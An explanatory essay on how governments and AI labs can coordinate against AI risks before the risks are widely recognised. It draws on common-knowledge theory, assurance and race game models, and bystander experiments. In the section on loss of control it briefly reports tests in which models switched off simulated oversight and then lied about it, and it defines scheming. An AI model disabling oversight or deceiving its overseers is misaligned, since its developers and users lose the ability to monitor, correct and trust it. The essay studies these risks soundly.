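# Coordinating responses to AI risks before they are widely recognised

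## From first warning to common knowledge

Some AI risks are too large for any one company, ministry or government to deal with alone, so the response has to consist of measures that work only if several parties take them. Such a response is hardest to organise early on, when a few people have seen credible signs of danger but most of those whose help they need have not. Even those few often cannot tell who else has seen the signs. The interval before recognition is the time between the first credible warning of a risk and the point at which everyone who must act knows of it and knows that the others know.

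### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose a laboratory tests a new AI model and finds that it gives beginners usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory sends its report only to the health ministry. The ministry now has private knowledge, which means it knows something that others whose help it needs do not.

A week later the interior ministry gets a copy of the report by another route, and neither ministry knows that the other has one. The finding is now mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows it but may not know that the others do. Both ministries could still do nothing, because they must both agree to take the model off the market, and a minister who thinks her colleague has never seen the report expects him to refuse.

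Then the head of the laboratory presents the report at a meeting that both ministers attend. Neither learns anything new about the model, but the findings are now common knowledge, meaning that each minister knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. One intermediate state would have arisen if an interior ministry official had seen the health ministry's copy listed in a register. The interior ministry would then have known that the health ministry knew, while the health ministry still believed that it was alone.

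An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has the same structure. Every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows until one of them says it aloud. David Hume argued in 1740 that people can act together only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and game theorists have since built formal models on the idea.

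Taken literally, common knowledge is an endless list of statements about who knows what, and no mind can hold one. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people use a shortcut, treating knowledge as shared to any depth when an event happens in the open and the witnesses can see each other witnessing it. In the second of the paper's two studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who both saw a coffee spill in a library. When the guards stood in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that the guards' knowledge of each other's knowledge had no limit. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5% did. The first study, which used written stories, found a smaller gap, with 63.3% accepting it for public events and 23.3% when only one character knew that the other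 knew.

The minority who saw common knowledge where there was none made a mistake that could do harm in a ministry. An official who receives an alarming report may assume that everyone relevant has read it and is counting on him to act, or that someone else is already dealing with it. The percentages come from small online samples judging everyday scenes, so they do not carry over to governments. But the results suggest why a meeting or a public statement creates common knowledge and circulating confidential copies does not.

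### The steps from detection to recognition

A risk usually becomes common knowledge in several steps. A few people detect it and become alarmed, but at first the alarm stays within their own circle. Specialists elsewhere then examine the evidence and reach some agreement. Next, a government or another authority acknowledges the risk. Finally, those who must act all know about it and know that the others know too. This sequence is a simplification, useful mainly for seeing where a warning can stall.

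Detection will often fall to the employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, and that they keep much of this private. The leading companies also use more capable systems internally than any they sell. Outsiders therefore start looking for risks later than insiders do. Insiders may also miss a dangerous ability until after release, because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

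People who are alarmed about an AI risk may be unable to share their concerns even when they want to. Commercial secrecy is the obvious reason. In biology and chemistry, researchers may also break national security law or a treaty by publishing a study of how much an AI system helps with weapons, and states classify much of the relevant data.

There are now standing efforts to establish expert agreement. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the safety report of Bengio and his colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its priorities, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a comparable body at the United Nations, has produced a *Preliminary Report*. On some of these risks, however, experts agree only that the question deserves research,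 not on the answer.

Official acknowledgement may add no facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown and then says it was his fault. Both of them already knew this, but now she knows that he knows. Similarly, when a minister confirms a danger that specialists have discussed for months, everyone who was waiting to see where the government stood learns that it recognises the danger too.

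The steps can come out of order. In 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park issued a declaration that named misuse, cybersecurity and "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, told Transformer in February 2026 that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Governments had acknowledged a class of risk in general terms before much of the evidence for it existed. A sudden accident could also make a danger common knowledge within a day, while experts were still arguing about the cause.

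Common knowledge is necessary only among those who must act together, and the size of that group depends on the measure. The maintainer and a few large users of a widely used program may be able to close a security hole by themselves, and publicity would help attackers. An agreement to slow the training of the most capable models would involve a small number of companies and governments, since almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States or China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. A new law needs much wider recognition because it requires a legislature and usually some public support.

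### The AI risks in question

Three kinds of risk are at issue: loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattack, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system must have the abilities to undermine human control, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use them that way, either because a person directs it to or because training has left it with goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. And people must have put it in a position to do harm, for instance by giving it access to cloud computing or permission to run code. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about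 what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause a real loss of control, but their evidence ends before December 2025 and so predates the AI incidents of 2026. Some experts think the worst scenarios are implausible, while others consider human extinction possible.

AI-enabled cyberattacks use AI to break into, steal from or damage computer systems. AI systems are good at finding weaknesses in software and writing malicious code. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, without human help. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people making decisions only at critical points. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses first, and it is unclear which side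 gains more.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that AI gives people without specialist training the knowledge they lack. Models can explain procedures, find errors in laboratory work and supply some of the practical know-how that people usually acquire in the lab. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at solving problems with virology protocols. But an attacker would also need equipment, controlled materials and skill in carrying out complex procedures. The few studies that measured how much AI helps novices with harmless stand-in tasks have given mixed results. Several developers still added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

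Warning signs, meaning any observations that should raise the estimate of a risk, differ by type of risk. Cyberattacks leave victims and logs, so evidence accumulates fairly openly, although a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection as much as AI. Secrecy limits the evidence about weapons. Many signs of loss of control come from experiments, and specialists disagree about what these imply for real use. The interval between first warning and wide recognition will probably be shortest for cyberattacks and longest for loss of control.

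### Acting too early and acting too late

Between the first warning of a risk and its wide recognition, decision-makers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting early may introduce measures that do not work or do harm, and these may then become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

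In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a similar double bind. A technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then it is so entrenched that it is hard to change. Collingridge was concerned about losing the power to change course. The evidence dilemma also includes the harm that people may suffer before the evidence is in.

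By a rough calculation, an early measure against a risk is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the risk is real, *H* is the harm the measure would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Between the first warning and common knowledge, nobody knows *p* with any confidence. Waiting improves the estimate of *p*, but it also tends to shrink *H*, because less of the harm can still be averted. *H* also depends on what other parties do, so a ministry or company that moves alone may bear the whole of *C* and avert almost nothing.

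Acting late can leave problems that cannot be fixed. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. Where hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, repairing a fault after deployment disrupts all of them. Major legislation also typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts will not have rules in place until much later.

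Acting early against a risk that never materialises also harms people, though less visibly. Broad limits on AI tools for finding software flaws would hamper the defenders who need them to protect their networks. Restrictions on biological AI tools could hold back work on drugs and vaccines. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Some existing rules decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models are run, which may make such thresholds less effective. False alarms can make people less likely to believe the next warning. If the harm never arrives, observers may be unable to tell whether the measure prevented it or the danger was imaginary, so a harmful mistake can go uncorrected for years.

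How the two errors compare therefore depends on the measure. If the fear proves groundless, a government can drop a requirement to report test results with little harm done. It is harder to make up lost years of medical research or regain control of a model already in circulation.

More evidence would ease the dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues note that poor incentives and coordination problems persist even when evidence is available. For example, a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, even if the delay is justified.

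### What different kinds of evidence can show

Research on the period between first warning and common knowledge includes game theory and laboratory experiments. Game theorists work out what parties would do given exact assumptions about what they know and want. They can prove that a certain kind of message is not enough to make joint action rational, but not that real officials reason that way. Experimenters test such predictions on people, and can identify causes because they change one condition at a time. However, the stakes are small and the participants seldom run ministries or companies.

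Historical cases from other hazards involve real stakes and real institutions, but each has many causes operating at once. Disasters are also better documented than dangers that someone dealt with quietly or alarms that came to nothing. Surveys can measure what people believe and, if the questions are right, what they think others believe. A gap between the two is direct evidence that knowledge is not yet common, though survey answers are poor predictors of what people would do.

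The AI incidents of 2026 are the most relevant evidence, since they show what companies and governments did when something went wrong. But they are few and recent, and much of the detail comes from the companies involved. Crisis exercises can expose a missing legal power or an unclear chain of command before an emergency does, but the players are responding to a scenario written for them. Plans and agreements show what the parties have promised and which powers they hold. Only using them, or at least rehearsing them seriously, can show whether the parties would keep those promises under pressure.

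## Game theory: why private warnings do not lead to joint action

Two governments can both have convincing evidence of a danger and want to deal with it, yet do nothing, even if neither is careless or selfish. Game theorists trace this to what each expects of the other.

### An assurance game

Suppose a widely used AI model gives attackers dangerous help, and two governments, A and B, must each decide whether to take it off the market. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each government, with A's number first.

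| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both act, attackers lose access and each government gets 4. If only A acts, its businesses lose the model while attackers can still use it from B's territory, so A gets 0. B gets 3 because it keeps the model and faces slightly less risk. If both wait, each gets 2.

This is an assurance game, in which each government wants to act if the other acts and to wait if the other waits. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither government could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both act, and in the other, both wait. Both governments would be better off if both acted, but neither can bring that about alone.

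Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B acting. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it acts and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it waits. Acting is therefore better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. Even a government that thinks its neighbour is 60% likely to act does better by waiting (2.6 against 2.4).

How sure A must be depends heavily on what happens to a government that acts alone. If allies promised compensation that raised that government's payoff from 0 to 1.5, any probability above 1/3 would be enough.

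A small change in the payoffs makes the problem much harder. If a government that waited while the other acted got 5 instead of 3, each would do better by waiting, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't solve it. The parties need an agreement with penalties for breaking it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the choice facing AI companies in these terms. But in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take such remarks as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals did, as in an assurance game. The remarks are weak evidence, since an executive risks little by saying he would support a pause that nobody expects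 to happen.

### Why confirmations may not help

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, found that A and B may be no more likely to act together after A tells B what it knows and B confirms that it has understood, however many confirmations follow. His example is closely related to an older puzzle in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

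Suppose that only A can detect the danger. If the danger is real, the two governments' computers automatically exchange messages. A's computer sends B a warning, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of failing to arrive, and the exchange ends at the first failure. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. If the danger is real, the payoffs are those in the table. If there is no danger, no messages go out, and each government does better by waiting, whatever the other does, because the model is useful and harmless.

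Suppose that the chance of danger is 49%, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and that one message in 20 fails. If B has heard nothing, either there is no danger (51%), or there is danger and A's message failed (5% of 49%, or about 2.5%). B therefore puts the probability of danger at under 5%. Since A waits when there is no danger, the probability B gives to A acting is also under 5%, far below 2/3, so B waits.

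Now take A when it knows of the danger, has sent its message and has had no reply. Either A's message failed, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and B's confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that A's own message failed is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*),

which is always more than half. With one failure in 20, it is 51.3%. If A's message failed, B has heard nothing and waits. A can thus give B's acting a probability of 48.7% at most, well short of 2/3, so A waits as well.

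The same calculation works for every later position. If B has received the message and confirmed it but has heard nothing since, its confirmation has more likely failed than not. In that case A has had no reply and waits, so B waits too. Repeating this step shows that both governments wait after any number of messages. If only one message in 100 failed, the exchange would average about 100 messages, and each government would usually know that the other knew, and know that it knew this, dozens of times over, but both would still wait. More reliable messages bring the probability that the last message failed, 1/(2 − *e*), closer to one half but never below it.

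Rubinstein's result depends on some strong assumptions, and relaxing them suggests ways to solve the problem. The chain of reasoning starts from the assumption that waiting is best when there is no danger. That assumption fails if the measure would benefit both governments even after a false alarm, as better protection against the theft of AI models might. Reducing the loss from acting alone would also help. With the compensation described above, A would need a probability of only 1/3, so it could act on an unanswered message.

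The automatic confirmations also make joint action harder. If the system carried a single message and allowed no reply, A would know that its message had a 95% chance of reaching B. If B acts on receiving it, A should act too, and B can count on A to do so. Joint action is then possible because neither government is waiting for a reply. It is not guaranteed, since both could also ignore the message. They therefore need to agree beforehand what the message means and what each will do when it comes.

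*Faulty Communication* extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of three or more whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A series of meetings, each between only some of the governments concerned, may therefore be a poor substitute for one meeting of them all. The result may also hold when the parties choose whether to communicate.

The least realistic assumption is that officials reason through an unlimited number of steps. A person who followed the argument for only three or four steps would see no reason to wait after ten confirmations. Laboratory experiments can test how people behave in games like these.

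### Private estimates and public announcements

In the email game, a government either knows of the danger or has heard nothing. More often, officials have an estimate and know that others have their own. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied such situations in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, each party sees the true state of affairs with a small private error.

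Suppose the payoffs in the table also depend on the severity of the danger, *s*, with each point of *s* taking one point off a government's payoff from waiting. A government then acts if it thinks the probability that its neighbour will act is above (2 − *s*)/3. Whatever its neighbour does, acting is best if *s* is above 2, and waiting is best if *s* is below −1, as it would be for a model whose benefits far outweigh its dangers. For values in between, two governments with common knowledge of *s* could settle on either both acting or both waiting.

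Small private errors remove this freedom. A government whose estimate is just below 2 realises that its neighbour's estimate may well be above 2, in which case the neighbour will certainly act. It therefore acts too. Its neighbour can work this out, so the level above which both are sure to act falls, and repeating the reasoning lowers it further. Similar reasoning, starting from low estimates, raises the level below which both are sure to wait.

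The two levels meet at a single cutoff. A government whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks its neighbour's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it puts the probability that the neighbour will act at 1/2. Acting and waiting are then equally good when (2 − *s*)/3 = 1/2, which puts the cutoff at *s* = 0.5. In the original table *s* is 0, which is below the cutoff. Both governments will therefore wait, even though their estimates are almost perfect and each would get 4 if they both acted. The argument requires their errors to be small compared with their initial uncertainty.

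Public information has a different effect because everyone who receives it knows that the others have it too. *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, models people who want to respond in proportion to the true state of affairs but also want to stay close to what others are doing. Suppose these two aims count equally, and everyone has a private estimate and a public one of the same accuracy. Someone who cared only about the truth would give each estimate half the weight. People who also want to match each other give the public estimate a weight of 2/3 and their own 1/3, because the public estimate also helps them predict how others will respond.

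The public estimate gets this extra weight even when it is wrong. Suppose the true danger is 5 on some scale, private estimates average 5 and a ministry announces 3. People will respond on average as if the danger were about 3.7, although the two estimates together would justify 4. Private errors largely cancel out across a big group, whereas a mistaken announcement pushes everyone the same way. A premature official reassurance could therefore stop people from acting on alarming evidence of their own, and a false official alarm could lead people to take costly measures that most of them privately doubted.

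Morris and Shin also found that making a public statement somewhat more accurate can leave people worse off, because they then rely on it too much. Lars Svensson pointed out in a 2006 comment on their paper that this can happen only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. That condition is demanding, but it may be possible among frontier developers whose staff have run tests that no ministry has seen.

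### Thresholds and concealed opinions

In larger groups, people also differ in how many others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting.

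If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the same person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet the first produces 100 rioters and the second only one. An observer who judged the crowds by their behaviour would badly underestimate the second crowd's willingness to riot.

The same could happen when employees of AI companies consider whether to sign a public warning. One signature might mean that only one person was worried, or that 99 others were waiting for somebody else to sign next. In the second case, persuading one more person to sign could bring in everyone.

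Timur Kuran, an economist who studied revolutions, explained why outsiders find it so hard to tell these cases apart. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes how people misstate their opinions in public when they expect honesty to harm them. Many citizens of Eastern Europe's communist states supported their governments in public and opposed them in private, so the speed of the collapse in 1989 surprised the opposition as well as the rulers. Concealment also hides people's thresholds, so nobody knows how close the group is to acting, including those who would act.

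In Kuran's account, people know what they think but hide it. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately worry but stay passive because each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both look like a lack of concern from outside, but they call for different remedies. Legal protection for employees who speak out makes honesty less risky, while publishing an anonymous survey corrects people's beliefs about each other.

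Granovetter's chain also depends on each person seeing what others have done, so support given in confidence cannot prompt the next person to act. A pledge can avoid this problem if it takes effect, and becomes public, only once a fixed number of people have signed. In the crowd where the riot failed, everyone was willing to act if the other 99 did. If the pledge had needed all 100 signatures to take effect, each person could have signed without any risk of acting alone.

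### Warnings between rivals

The models so far assume that warnings are honest and believed. Competitors have good reason to be less trusting, because a company can gain time by frightening its rival into slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, addresses this problem with two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

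One result is a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in a state after the conditions that produced it have changed. The labs in the model fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting so high that warnings do not reach it. Even compelling evidence then does not lead them to coordinate on safety work.

Such a trap can be hard to leave. Suppose each of two labs will stop for safety work only when it puts the risk at 90%, and believes that its rival has the same rule. New evidence then raises both estimates to 70%, and neither lab stops. Even if both would like to change the rule, each could have a good reason not to lower its own threshold to 70%, because it would then be stopping alone.

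The paper's other result is that selective disclosure, in which a lab shares only the evidence that makes a danger look most severe, can undermine trust in all the evidence the labs share. Suppose a lab gives a danger a probability of 10% before it hears from its rival. If the rival always warns of a real danger and sends a false warning in only 5% of harmless cases, a warning raises the probability to 69%. If the lab suspects that its rival could select equally alarming results in half of all harmless cases, the same warning raises it to only 18%. The suspicion also weakens warnings from a rival that has shared all its evidence, because the lab cannot tell that the evidence is complete.

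According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible when the receiving lab is close to verifying the evidence itself. Suppose the receiving lab in the example could run a test that exposed nine out of ten false warnings and never rejected a true one. False warnings would then survive in only 5% of harmless cases, and a warning that passed the test would bring the probability of danger back to 69%. A lab that expected its rival to run such a test would also have less to gain from exaggerating.

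This condition creates a problem before a risk is widely recognised. The lab with the most advanced model will often see a new danger first, but a rival far behind may have no comparable model on which to repeat the test. The earliest warnings would then come from the labs whose claims rivals find hardest to check. Labs could make their warnings easier to check by sharing test methods or letting an independent evaluator run the tests. Incident channels between governments could also help if they carried evidence as well as conclusions. But helping a rival verify a warning may also reveal how the model works, which would help the rival catch up.

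The paper also uses the model to assess whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming is the pursuit of hidden goals by an AI system that appears to comply. A shared scoring method would leave labs less room to exaggerate, provided they agreed on it before any of them had a warning to send. The model has only two labs, and the argument about distrust still needs testing against the behaviour of real companies.

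### Whether a warning shot would slow a race

A warning that everybody believes may still fail to stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, analyses two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The state that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe, and the two states divide a prize *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

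- for the state that deploys first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other state: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with coming second. The state therefore prefers to deploy first whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of a safe system is 50%, deployment costs 10 and the loser gets nothing. Doubling the cost of catastrophe then has the following effect.

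| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −10 | −60 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −50 | −100 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 40 | 40 |

Each state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more by coming second. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any state from deploying. In the example, the region covers prizes from 20 to 120 when *D* is 100, and from 20 to 220 when *D* is 200.

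Tan concludes that a warning shot, an actual event short of catastrophe that could show a wide audience that a risk is real, would not slow the race by itself. Both states would raise their estimates of *D*, but *D* does not affect the decision. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each state believed its own system was safer. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%. Going first then adds an advantage of *D* × (50% − 40%), because it keeps the less careful rival from deploying. This advantage is 10 when *D* is 100 and 20 when *D* is 200, so the worse a state expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to hurry.

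At least some officials talk as if second place were worth nothing. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Which payoffs would reverse the result

Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy, so restraint cannot prevent a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both can hold back, that each gets 0 if they do, and that if both race, each has an even chance of deploying first. With *D* at 100, a state that races gets −10 if its rival holds back and −30 on average if its rival also races. A state that holds back gets 0 if its rival does too and −50 if its rival races.

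Each state now wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so the race has become an assurance game. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above 2/3, the same threshold as in the game between the two governments. A warning shot that raises *D* to 200 changed nothing in Tan's model, but here it makes restraint much easier by lowering the threshold to 1/4.

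Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation reached a related conclusion in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the risk from AGI that pursues the wrong goals outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas states already in a race take each other's acceleration as given. They disagree about whether two racing states can come to believe in each other's restraint. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would help while both are far from success, because a state that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time would have no need to rush. But a state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

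The effect of a warning shot also depends on what people learn from it. If they conclude that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, *D* rises and Tan's result holds. But they might instead conclude that a safe system is much less likely. If *π* fell from 50% to 5% in the example, the expected prize would fall from 50 to 5, less than the cost of deployment, and neither state would go first. The advantage of hurrying also shrinks if each state expects its rival to be more careful, or to use any extra time for safety work. If a state gives its rival a 60% chance of success and itself 50%, it does better to let the rival go first once *D* is above 400.

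The size and division of the prize are also open to question. In the example, neither state would race if the loser received more than 40% of the prize. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits from AGI, but a state that expects its rival to dominate it may not believe the promise. The prize may also be smaller than the racers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes a payoff table in which a party that races alone gets 3, no more than it would get if neither raced, while the party left behind gets 0. The winner benefits only if it keeps control of its systems, and it could lose much of its lead if thieves steal its model. If racing alone brings no gain over mutual restraint, each state's main reason to race is the fear that the other will.

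Tan's other remedy is to impose a loss only on the state or company that deploys first. The first deployer would have to deposit money beforehand and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a private loss of more than 80 in the event of failure would remove the advantage of going first, and a loss of 200 would make the winner weigh the harm to both states. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so the remedy best suits severe but survivable accidents. It also needs an authority that can hold the deposit. A government could require one from companies on its territory, but no authority has that power over the United States and China.

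Other models of AI races make different assumptions about who suffers from a failure. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster hits only the developer that cuts corners, so a bigger disaster does discourage risk-taking. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead to premature deployment, but also that companies may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Such a delay makes sense only if the company that waits would survive its rival's failure. Tan's result therefore fits a global loss of control better than an ordinary product failure or a cyberattack whose damage falls mainly on one company and its customers.

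### Restraint that rivals can see

Even if mutual restraint is possible, each side needs to know whether the other is keeping to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. A company that stops still earns from what it has already built, and the danger ends once both have stopped. A company does better to stop when the risk of disaster outweighs the growth in profits from continuing. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, a greater risk makes the latest possible stopping date earlier. With one set of values from the paper, doubling the initial risk cuts the time until that date from about 3.5 units to 1.7.

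This is the opposite of Tan's finding, because a company in this model can lead its rival to stop by stopping first. The mechanism weakens when the rival is slow to notice, since in the meantime the company that has stopped falls further behind and remains exposed to the danger the rival is creating. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

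*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a similar delay for companies that might agree to slow down without stopping. A company that secretly returns to full speed builds up a lead before anyone finds out. If the agreed pace is half speed and detection takes six months, the lead is three months of development. With any delay, a race between the two companies is an equilibrium. A joint slowdown can also be an equilibrium, depending on how the risk of disaster compares with the gain from speed. No slowdown can last if the risk is too low, but if it is high enough, a slowdown can last however slow detection is. For some risks in between, both companies can be kept to the agreed pace by the fear that cheating would start a race once it was discovered.

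Trust matters even when monitoring is good. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever the risk. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing until disaster strikes are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares the situation with nuclear arms control and argues that companies would need to share information about their progress and have ways to verify it. But at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make companies less likely to stop. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait to find out instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe enough for both companies only when detection is faster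 still.

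## Laboratory experiments on shared danger

Psychologists and economists have tested how people behave in situations like those that game theorists analyse, using smoke, small sums of money or invented prices to represent a danger that nobody can deal with alone. Participants sometimes cooperated when the theory predicted they would not, and sometimes failed to cooperate when the benefits clearly outweighed the sacrifice.

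### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later, white smoke began coming through a wall vent. According to a psychology textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, the researchers watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened and filled the room.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
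|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | Someone in 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |

If the three students in each group had behaved as students did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. With only eight groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, which is still well below 98%.

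The result with the actors is less revealing. Grace (2021) points out in *Beyond fire alarms* that people normally share information and partly defer to each other, so a student who sees two calm companions has some reason to think the smoke is harmless. The groups of three students are more troubling because none of them had any such information to share.

One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, since each student may have tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted. Those who had not reported the smoke said instead that they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been unaware of the others' influence, or unwilling to admit it.

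Part of the delay was in noticing the smoke. Students who were alone typically noticed it in under five seconds, whereas the first person in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley thought people in groups kept their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare.

A related experiment suggests another cause. Participants heard someone in a different room apparently having a seizure. Those who believed that only they could hear it were much more likely to help than those who believed four others could hear it too, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. The participants could not see one another, so other people's calm expressions could not have misled them. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, gives the usual explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because they assume others will step in.

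Later evidence is mixed. Dominic Abrams, a psychologist who reran the smoke experiment for a film, told Grace that people were always slower when they were not alone, but he and his colleagues did not write up the results. Recordings of real emergencies are more encouraging. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular beliefs, describes a study of videos of public conflicts in three places, in which someone intervened about 90% of the time, and most often when many people were present.

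The two findings can both be true. If each of ten bystanders has a 20% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 89%. In the smoke-filled room, however, the group was less likely to respond than one person alone. The type of emergency probably matters, since a fight in the street is easier to recognise than smoke from a vent. The early signs of an AI risk are usually harder to recognise, like the smoke.

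### Private messages and a loudspeaker

One person can report smoke alone, but two governments in an assurance game need to coordinate. Coordination is a form of mutualistic cooperation, in which everyone gains. De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, distinguish this from altruistic cooperation, in which one person accepts a loss to benefit another.

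Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested in 2014 how much people must know about each other's knowledge before they will risk coordinating. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a version in which participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns. Buns were worth making only if the butcher made hot dogs, which he did only when the day's price was high enough. Participants learned the price in one of four ways.

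| How the news travelled | Bakers who made buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told the baker but not the butcher | About 10% |
| The messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew | Just under half |
| The butcher also knew that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker would learn this | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone | More than under any other condition |

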